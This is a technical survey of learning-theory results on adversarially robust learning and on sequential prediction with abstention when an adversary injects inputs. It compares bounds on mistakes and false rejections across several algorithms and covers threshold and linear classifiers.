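In 2021, when the best inductive bound was exponential in d, Montasser and colleagues suggested that robust learning might be inherently easier with access to the test set. The 2026 theorems change the comparison, because an inductive classifier can also label a test set. In the table, r is the relaxed robust shattering dimension from 2021.

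| | Inductive, 2019 | Transductive, 2021 | Inductive, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realizable error with n examples, up to logarithms | d·d*/n | d/n | d/n |
| Radius at which a classifier in H must be perfect | γ | 2γ | γ |
| Training inputs | clean | may be perturbed | clean |
| Classifier used | a vote | a member of H | a vote |
| Guarantee when d is infinite | none | yes, if r is finite | none |

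The inductive learner now has the same dependence on d and competes with the best classifier against the real adversary. In the threshold example, the doubled radius keeps the transductive bound at 28.6% or higher, while the bagging bound falls to zero as the sample grows.

But the transductive bound has much smaller constants. It is about d·log₂(2n)/n, compared with 60d/n for the expected error of binomial bagging, so the inductive bound is lower only if n exceeds 2⁵⁹. The 2021 transductive bound is therefore stronger for any realistic dataset when some classifier in H is perfect at the doubled radius.

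In the worst case over distributions and perturbation sets, access to the test set reduces the number of training examples needed by at most a logarithmic factor. This is because transductive learning can need nearly as many training examples as ordinary inductive learning even without an adversary, and bagging now achieves the ordinary inductive rate when there is an adversary.

The transductive learner still tolerates perturbed training inputs, which the bagging proofs do not cover. If the adversary moves a training input from x to z, RERM protects the perturbations of z, which may not include all those of x. The counting proof also assumes that a given subset always leads to the same classifier, whichever other example is left out. An adversary that perturbs the training inputs after seeing the whole sample can violate this assumption.

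The transductive learner also labels the whole test set with a single member of H, while the bagging learner may need thousands of voters. The 2021 method, which switches to the closest labeling that H can produce, works for the vote's labels too, but finding that labeling may be computationally hard.

The transductive bound depends on the perturbation set through r. In the 2021 example with every classifier on the inputs from 0 to 1, r is only 5, but d is infinite, so the bagging theorems give no guarantee. The graph-based learner of 2022 also adapts to U, and its guarantee is relative to the best classifier at the original radius, but it has no known practical version.

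## 2023 to 2026: streams in which an adversary injects inputs

PQ learning requires clean training data and a whole batch of test inputs, and many systems have neither. A diagnostic tool, for example, may have to diagnose each patient, or refer them to a doctor, before the next one arrives. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) proposed a model for this case.

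### The injection model

Before the stream begins, the adversary chooses a clean distribution D and a correct rule f from H. Each of the T rounds then has four steps:

1. The adversary decides whether to inject an input of its choice. If it doesn't, the input is a fresh draw from D, which the adversary cannot see before it decides.
2. The learner receives the input but doesn't learn where it came from.
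3. The learner answers 0 or 1, or abstains.
4. The learner sees the correct label.

The adversary may inject any number of inputs but cannot falsify labels. An oblivious adversary chooses all its injections before the stream begins, while an adaptive one can base them on the learner's answers and on earlier clean inputs.

The learner is penalized for mistakes on both clean and injected inputs, but for abstentions only on clean inputs, where they are false rejections. It can count its mistakes, but it can never determine which abstentions were false rejections.

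The labels partly make up for the missing test batch. The adversary gains nothing by repeating an input that the learner got wrong, because the learner has already seen its label. But the learner has no data it can trust to be clean, since every injected input joins the training data for later rounds.

In some applications the labels arrive without extra effort. *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a computer that guesses which way a program will branch and starts work on that branch. A wrong guess wastes work and abstaining means waiting, but either way the computer soon evaluates the condition and finds the correct branch.

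### Thresholds with and without abstention

Suppose that H contains the thresholds between 0 and 1, that every input is an injection, and that the learner must always answer. The adversary first submits 0.5. If the learner answers 0, the correct label is 1, and if it answers 1, the correct label is 0. Either way, half of the thresholds still fit. The adversary then submits the midpoint of the remaining interval, and so on. The learner is wrong in every round, and infinitely many thresholds always remain. (The adversary has to choose f in advance, but it can predict the answers of a deterministic learner. A learner that guesses at random is still wrong half the time.)

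The largest number of mistakes that an adversary can force in this way is the Littlestone dimension of the class. For thresholds, the Littlestone dimension is infinite, although the VC dimension is 1. If all inputs were clean, ERM would make only about log T mistakes.

With abstention, the unanimity rule of Rivest and Sloan solves the problem. The learner abstains on inputs between the largest input seen with label 0 and the smallest seen with label 1, and never makes a mistake. The i-th clean input can fall into this gap only if it is closer to the threshold than all earlier clean inputs on its side. The adversary can choose when clean inputs arrive but not their values, so each of the first i clean inputs is equally likely to be the i-th, and the probability of a false rejection is at most 2/i. Injected inputs can only narrow the gap. Over a million rounds, the expected number of false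 rejections is at most about 28.

The unanimity rule fails for intervals because it abstains on every new point as long as every label is 0. Goel and colleagues explain that the rule works for all distributions only if the star number of H is finite. The star number is the size of the largest set of points for which H contains a reference classifier and, for each point in the set, a classifier that differs from the reference at that point and no other point in the set. It is infinite for intervals and for most classes of interest.

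A learner can avoid this problem by risking a few mistakes. For intervals, it looks at the nearest earlier input on each side of the new one, treating the ends of the line as inputs with label 0. If the two labels match, it predicts that label. Otherwise it abstains. It can make only one mistake, because that mistake reveals a point inside the interval. After that, each end of the interval behaves like a threshold, so the learner makes at most about 56 false rejections in a million rounds.

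### Learning from mistakes when the clean distribution is known

For a general class, the learner needs to measure how much it would learn from a mistake. Let V be the set of classifiers in H that fit all the labels so far, and let ρ_k(V) be the probability that V shatters k fresh inputs from D. In particular, ρ_1(V) is the probability that the classifiers in V disagree about a clean input. A learner that knows D can calculate these probabilities.

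The learner of Goel and colleagues works with one value of k at a time, starting with k = d. For a new input x, it splits V into the part that gives x the label 0 and the part that gives it the label 1. If both parts have a ρ_k of at least 60% of ρ_k(V), the learner abstains. Otherwise it answers with the label whose part has the larger ρ_k. If that label is wrong, only the other part survives, so ρ_k falls by at least 40%. Once ρ_k is at most T^(−k), the learner moves on to k − 1. When ρ_1 is at most 1/T, it switches to the unanimity rule, which from then on causes at most one false rejection on average.

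For thresholds, ρ_1 is the probability of the gap. Any input in the gap splits it in two, and the two parts can't both have 60% of the probability, so the learner always answers. Each mistake at least halves the gap. With T = 1,000,000, the learner makes at most 20 mistakes and then has at most one false rejection in expectation. The unanimity rule makes no mistakes but about 28 false rejections.

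In general, the learner rarely abstains on clean inputs because of a fact about shattering. If both parts of V shatter the same k points, then V shatters those points together with x. It follows that

ρ_k(part 0) + ρ_k(part 1) ≤ ρ_k(V) + Pr[ V shatters x and k fresh clean inputs ].

When the learner abstains, the left side is at least 1.2·ρ_k(V), so the last term is at least 0.2·ρ_k(V). But if x is clean, that term averages only ρ_(k+1)(V). By Markov's inequality, the learner abstains on a clean input with probability at most 5·ρ_(k+1)(V)/ρ_k(V). The learner has already reduced ρ_(k+1) to T^(−(k+1)), and ρ_k is still above T^(−k), so this probability is at most 5/T.

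Reducing ρ_k from at most 1 to T^(−k) takes on the order of k·log T mistakes. Summing over k gives a bound of order d²·log T mistakes, with at most 6d false rejections on average. For d = 10 and a million rounds, d²·log T is about 1,400. The bounds hold against adaptive adversaries.

### Paths in a tree: the case of an unknown distribution

A learner that doesn't know D can't calculate ρ_k, and it can't simply estimate ρ_k from the stream, because the adversary may have injected most of the inputs. For classes of VC dimension 1, Goel and colleagues still achieved an error (mistakes plus false rejections) of order √(T·log T), or about 3,700 for a million rounds. For axis-aligned rectangles in p dimensions, their bound is p times as large.

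Every class of VC dimension 1 has a tree structure, once the labels of some inputs are switched. The inputs are nodes, and each classifier outputs 1 along a path that starts at the root and 0 everywhere else. Edelman and Goel (2026) showed in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* that the 2023 method relies on a count that drops with every mistake. Let v be the deepest node that has appeared with the label 1. The learner counts the earlier inputs below v. If a new input x below v had the label 1, the path would have to run through x, and earlier inputs on other branches would drop out of the count. When the data don't already determine the label of x, the learner answers 0 if at least s inputs would drop out, and abstains otherwise.

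Each mistake lowers the count by at least s, and each round raises it by at most 1, so the learner makes at most about T/s mistakes. The learner abstains only if nearly all the earlier inputs below v are also below x. In any set of clean inputs, at most a constant times s can be in this position. Each of the first i clean inputs is equally likely to come last, so the i-th causes a false rejection with probability of order s/i. The expected number of false rejections is therefore of order s·log T. The bounds on mistakes and false rejections balance when s is about √(T/log T).

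### Why √T is unavoidable

Edelman and Goel also proved that every learner that doesn't know D has an error of order √T on some class of VC dimension 1, even against an oblivious adversary.

The construction uses a tree in which every node has 1,000 children, and a random path from the root. The stream has T = 1,000,000 inputs, split into 1,000 blocks of 1,000. The inputs in a block are random children of one node on the path, and each block moves one step further down. Of that node's 1,000 children, the next node on the path has the label 1 and the others have the label 0. The adversary picks one block at random and declares its distribution to be D, which makes all the other blocks injections.

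The blocks look alike, so the learner can't tell which one is clean. When it sees a new node before the label 1 has appeared in the block, answering 0 is wrong with probability at least 1/1,000, and abstaining is a false rejection with probability 1/1,000, the chance that the block is clean. The best strategy is to abstain on every such node, which results in about 430 false rejections on average. A learner that always answers 0 for new nodes makes about 630 mistakes. If the learner knew D, it could identify the clean block, and its error would fall from order √T to order log T.

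*Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) extended the lower bound to unequal error rates. For every α between 0 and 1, any learner must make at least T^α/32 mistakes or T^(1−α)/2 false rejections on average against some oblivious adversary. The 2023 method achieves this trade-off for VC dimension 1, up to a logarithmic factor.

### Witnesses for linear classifiers

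To go beyond VC dimension 1, Edelman and Goel replaced single inputs in the count with small groups of earlier examples. Each group, which they call a robust witness, can determine the label of another input whatever else the adversary injects.

In the plane, a witness can consist of two points, u₁ and u₂. A linear classifier ranks inputs by a weighted sum of their coordinates and gives the label 1 to those whose sum exceeds a threshold. Suppose p has the label 1, and the vector from p to a new input x points in the same direction as the vector from u₂ to u₁. Any classifier that ranks u₁ above u₂ must then rank x above p, and so give x the label 1. If x has the label 0, u₁ cannot rank above u₂.

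For each pair of earlier examples, the learner counts how many of the three rankings (above, equal or below) are consistent with all the other labels. It answers only if a mistake would reduce the total over all pairs by a set amount. This gives an error of order T^(2/3), or 10,000 for a million rounds, up to logarithmic factors. It was the first bound for linear classifiers in the plane without knowledge of D, and it holds against adaptive adversaries. Blum and colleagues had shown in 2021 that an attacker who adds correctly labeled training examples can prevent a learner from learning this class if it cannot abstain.

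More generally, Edelman and Goel use the inference dimension, a measure from active learning. It is the smallest k such that, in any set of k inputs, the label of at least one can be inferred from the labels and rankings of the others. The error is then of order T^(1−1/k), up to logarithmic factors. Linear classifiers in the plane have k = 5, which would give only T^(4/5), or about 63,000 when T is one million. In three or more dimensions k is infinite, and the method gives no bound.

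### AbstainBoost: trying every possible clean sample

Yu and Blanchard gave the first learner for all classes of finite VC dimension when D is unknown and the adversary is oblivious. With a clean sample, the learner could estimate the shattering probabilities and proceed much as the 2023 method does. It doesn't know which inputs are clean, so their algorithm, AbstainBoost, runs a separate weak learner for each set of rounds up to a certain size. Each weak learner treats the inputs from its set of rounds as clean, and for at least one of them they are.

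The shattering probabilities can be as small as T^(−d), which is 10^(−60) for d = 10 and a million rounds. No sample from the stream is large enough to estimate this by simple counting. However, a sample contains far more groups than inputs. For example, 1,000 inputs form 2.6 × 10²³ groups of ten. Yu and Blanchard showed that the share of groups that are shattered is a good enough estimate if the weak learner chooses k according to the ratios between successive shattering probabilities.

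AbstainBoost then combines the weak learners, nearly all of which have the wrong sample. It excludes any that have made more mistakes than a good one would. A weak learner that has answered many times and is still included must have been right nearly every time. AbstainBoost therefore ignores each weak learner's first answers. It takes a majority vote if enough of the weak learners past that stage answer, and abstains if not. The full algorithm uses several layers of such votes.

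For any α up to 1/3, the algorithm makes on the order of T^(3α) mistakes and

d²·(log T)^(5/3)·T^(1−α)

false rejections on average. With α = 1/4, both grow like T^(3/4), apart from the other factors. For d = 10 and a million rounds, this means about 32,000 mistakes, but the bound on false rejections is 250 million, far more than the length of the stream. No other choice of α brings it below a million. The result thus proves that such classes are learnable, but guarantees nothing useful for a stream of this length.

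### One potential instead of d levels

In November 2026, Blanchard and colleagues improved the bounds for both known and unknown distributions. When D is known, the factor d² in the 2023 bound arises because the learner starts afresh at each level. After it has reduced ρ_10 to almost nothing, for example, ρ_9 may still be close to 1. The new learner combines all levels into a weighted shattering potential,

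Θ(V) = 1 + β·ρ_1(V) + β²·ρ_2(V) + ... + β^d·ρ_d(V).

It abstains if each of the two labels for x would leave more than three quarters of Θ(V). Otherwise it answers with the label that would leave more. A mistake therefore reduces the potential by at least a quarter. The potential is at most (1 + β)^d at the start and never falls below 1, so the number of mistakes is at most

d·ln(1 + β) / ln(4/3).

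The limit on false rejections follows from the same fact about shattering. Multiplying the inequality for each k by β^k and summing shows that the extra terms exceed half of Θ(V) whenever the learner abstains. For a clean input, the average of these terms is at most Θ(V)/β, because each involves ρ_(k+1) but is weighted by only β^k. The learner therefore abstains on a clean input with probability at most 2/β.

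With β = T, the learner makes at most two false rejections on average. For d = 10 and a million rounds, it makes at most 480 mistakes, with all constants included. The mistake bound grows as d·log T, as Goel and colleagues had conjectured, and holds against adaptive adversaries.

### A potential that repeated inputs cannot dilute

When D is unknown, the learner has to estimate ρ_k from the stream itself. It could remove the labels of k earlier examples, keep all the other labels, and check whether the classifiers that fit those labels shatter the k inputs. It could then use the share of groups that pass this test as its estimate, but an adversary can easily distort the share by repeating inputs. If the adversary submits 1,000 copies of an input and the learner removes the label of one copy, the other copies still fix that label. None of the copies passes the test for k = 1, so the share falls,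 although the set V hasn't changed.

Blanchard and colleagues therefore use a total instead of a share. Each group of k examples that passes the test contributes β^k to the potential, and the empty group contributes 1. Copies that fail the test now leave the potential unchanged instead of reducing it. The rule for answering and abstaining stays the same.

A new example can raise this potential by a factor of at most 1 + β, while a mistake lowers it by at least a quarter. The potential starts at 1 and never falls below 1. After M mistakes in T rounds, it follows that

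1 ≤ (3/4)^M · (1 + β)^(T−M),

so M is at most about 3.5·βT when β is small.

To bound false rejections, suppose the adversary is oblivious. Call an input seen so far bad if the learner would have abstained on it had it arrived last. For each bad input, the groups containing it must account for a large part of the potential. Since no group has more than d members, there are at most about 2d/β bad inputs. The first i clean inputs are equally likely to arrive in any order, so the i-th is bad with probability at most about 2d/(βi). Summing these probabilities bounds the number of false rejections by (d/β)·log T, up to a constant. A refinement removes the logarithm by giving older examples more weight, so that the learner resolves old uncertainties first.

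For any 0 ≤ α < 1, the learner makes on the order of T^α mistakes and d·T^(1−α) false rejections. Ignoring constants, the product of the two numbers is dT, which is ten million for d = 10 and a million rounds. The two are equal at √(dT), or about 3,200. Limiting mistakes to 1,000 means accepting 10,000 false rejections, and limiting them to 100 means accepting 100,000, a tenth of the stream. Blanchard and colleagues also proved a matching lower bound by running d copies of the tree construction side by side, so only constant factors remain open.

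As a share of the stream, the balanced error is √(d/T), the same rate as in the batch lower bound for PQ learning.

The next table compares the main bounds for a million rounds. It ignores constants, which can matter. With the constant in the simpler proof, for example, the bound on mistakes in the last row would be about 11,000.

| Clean distribution | VC dimension | Adversary | Mistakes | False rejections |
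|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known (2023) | 10 | adaptive | d²·log T = 1,400 | d = 10 |
| Known (November 2026) | 10 | adaptive | d·log T = 140 | 1 |
| Unknown (2023) | 1 | adaptive | √(T·log T) = 3,700 | √(T·log T) = 3,700 |
| Unknown (February 2026) | 10 | oblivious | T^(3/4) = 32,000 | more than T |
| Unknown (November 2026) | 10 | oblivious | √(dT) = 3,200 | √(dT) = 3,200 |

None of the general learners is practical. AbstainBoost runs an exponential number of weak learners, and calculating the weighted potentials typically takes time exponential in d.

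### Adaptive adversaries

The argument about bad inputs fails against an adaptive adversary. If the clean inputs had arrived in a different order, the adversary would have injected other inputs, so the proof can no longer swap clean inputs within a fixed stream. As of November 2026, it was an open question whether every class of finite VC dimension is learnable against adaptive adversaries when D is unknown.

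Yu and Blanchard found a sufficient condition, which is that H has a finite reduction dimension. Fixing the labels of a few inputs leaves a smaller class of classifiers that fit them, and H has a finite reduction dimension if only a polynomial number of different smaller classes can arise on any n inputs. The weak learners can then estimate the shattering probabilities accurately for all the smaller classes at once, including any that the adversary steers them towards. Linear classifiers meet this condition in any number of dimensions.

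Blanchard and colleagues improved the trade-off for such classes. Their learner also tries many possible clean samples, but it describes each by a short list of shattered groups, so it has far fewer candidates to combine. For linear classifiers in p dimensions, it makes on the order of T^α + p⁵·(log T)⁵ mistakes and p⁵·T^(1−α)·(log T)⁵ false rejections. The dependence on T is nearly optimal, but for p = 9 (d = 10) and a million rounds, the factor p⁵·(log T)⁵ alone is about 30 billion.

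### Labels that stay hidden after an abstention

In a harder version of the model, the learner sees the correct label only if it answers. When D is known, the bounds are the same in this version. The 2023 learner keeps its guarantee if it ignores the labels of inputs on which it abstained, and the November 2026 learner updates V only after mistakes.

When D is unknown, the learner's decisions determine which labels it sees, so the labeled clean inputs are no longer a random selection. Blanchard and colleagues solve this by keeping every input in the history without its label. The learner uses labels only to narrow V after mistakes, and its potential counts the groups of past inputs that V still shatters. It also resets V to the full class at regular intervals, about every 44,000 rounds in the example. The resets limit the number of different sets V that the proof has to cover.

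Against oblivious adversaries, this learner matches the earlier bounds up to constants, except for an extra d·(log T)³ false rejections. For d = 10 and a million rounds, this term is about 30,000, much larger than √(dT), and it becomes unimportant only in streams of hundreds of millions of inputs. The bounds for adaptive adversaries and finite reduction dimension also hold with hidden labels.

### Thresholds with noisy labels

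All these learners rule out a classifier as soon as it disagrees with a label, so a wrong label can make them rule out the correct classifier. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (Heinzler, 2025) studies the simplest noisy case, in which H contains thresholds, the learner knows D, and each label is independently wrong with probability η < 1/2. Only mistakes beyond those of the correct classifier count. The paper also corrects inaccuracies in the 2023 proofs.

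The learner again abstains wherever the remaining thresholds disagree, but it updates them only after collecting enough evidence. It divides the uncertain region into three parts with equal probability under D and waits until

M = 16·ln T / (1 − 2η)²

inputs have fallen into the middle part. It then removes every threshold that makes many more errors on these inputs than the best one.

The learner counts only inputs in the middle part of the uncertain region. If it counted all inputs in the region, the adversary could waste the update by crowding them near one end, where they would give little information about most thresholds. When the middle part contains M inputs, at least M/2 of them lie between the correct threshold and at least one of the outer parts. Every threshold in that outer part disagrees with the correct one on those inputs. Noise is very unlikely to hide that many disagreements,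 so each update removes at least a third of the uncertain region.

On average, the learner makes at most one excess mistake, and its false rejections grow like (log T)². For η = 10% and a million rounds, M is about 345 and the bound is 28,000 false rejections, compared with 28 without noise. The proof treats the inputs as fixed before the noise is drawn, so it covers only oblivious adversaries. Heinzler explains that the shattering method doesn't carry over directly because its learner answers inside the uncertain region, and the adversary could keep injecting inputs outside the middle part, causing mistakes without ever triggering an update.

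### Arbitrary labels

*Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention* (Montasser, 2026) lets the adversary choose every label freely. The learner tries to make only slightly more mistakes than the best classifier in H makes on the whole stream. AbstainBoost doesn't suit this goal, because its vote can multiply the number of mistakes. If the best classifier is wrong on 5% of a million inputs, even doubling its mistakes would add 50,000.

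Montasser's learner uses brackets. A bracket is a pair of classifiers in which the upper one outputs 1 whenever the lower one does. It contains h if h lies between the two. For example, the thresholds at 0.51 and 0.48 form a bracket that contains the threshold at 0.50. Each bracket defines an expert that answers where its two classifiers agree and abstains where they don't. If the bracket contains h, its expert either agrees with h or abstains, so it never makes a mistake that h avoids.

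The learner needs a collection of brackets that covers all of H, with experts that rarely abstain on clean inputs. It builds the brackets from the whole history, injections included, and requires the two classifiers in each bracket to agree on every past input. They then agree on all the clean inputs too, so the learner doesn't have to identify which inputs were clean, and extra injections do no harm. If the bracket classifiers come from a class of finite VC dimension, standard learning theory implies that they rarely disagree on new clean inputs.

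The learner abstains for a first block of about T^(1−α) rounds, then builds new brackets at the start of each later block. In each later round it picks an expert at random, favoring those with fewer mistakes in the current block. Up to logarithms and factors that depend on the class, it makes T^((1+α)/2) excess mistakes and T^(1−α) false rejections. With α = 1/3, both are T^(2/3), or 10,000 for a million rounds. If some classifier in H is perfect, the number of mistakes falls to T^α, and setting α = 1/2 makes both √T.

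For linear classifiers in nine dimensions with α = 1/3, the full formulas give about 120,000 excess mistakes and 44,000 false rejections in a million rounds, ignoring constants. If some linear classifier is perfect, the bound on mistakes falls to about 15,000. These bounds hold against adaptive adversaries, so for a million rounds they give a stronger guarantee than the reduction-dimension bound, which exceeds the number of rounds.

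Montasser also covers neural networks whose units output 0 or 1, by combining brackets for the individual units. Similar bounds hold when labels stay hidden after abstentions and the best classifier is judged only on the rounds the learner answers. The method doesn't extend to every class of finite VC dimension, because for some classes of VC dimension 2 the number of brackets needed can grow arbitrarily fast as the brackets become narrower.
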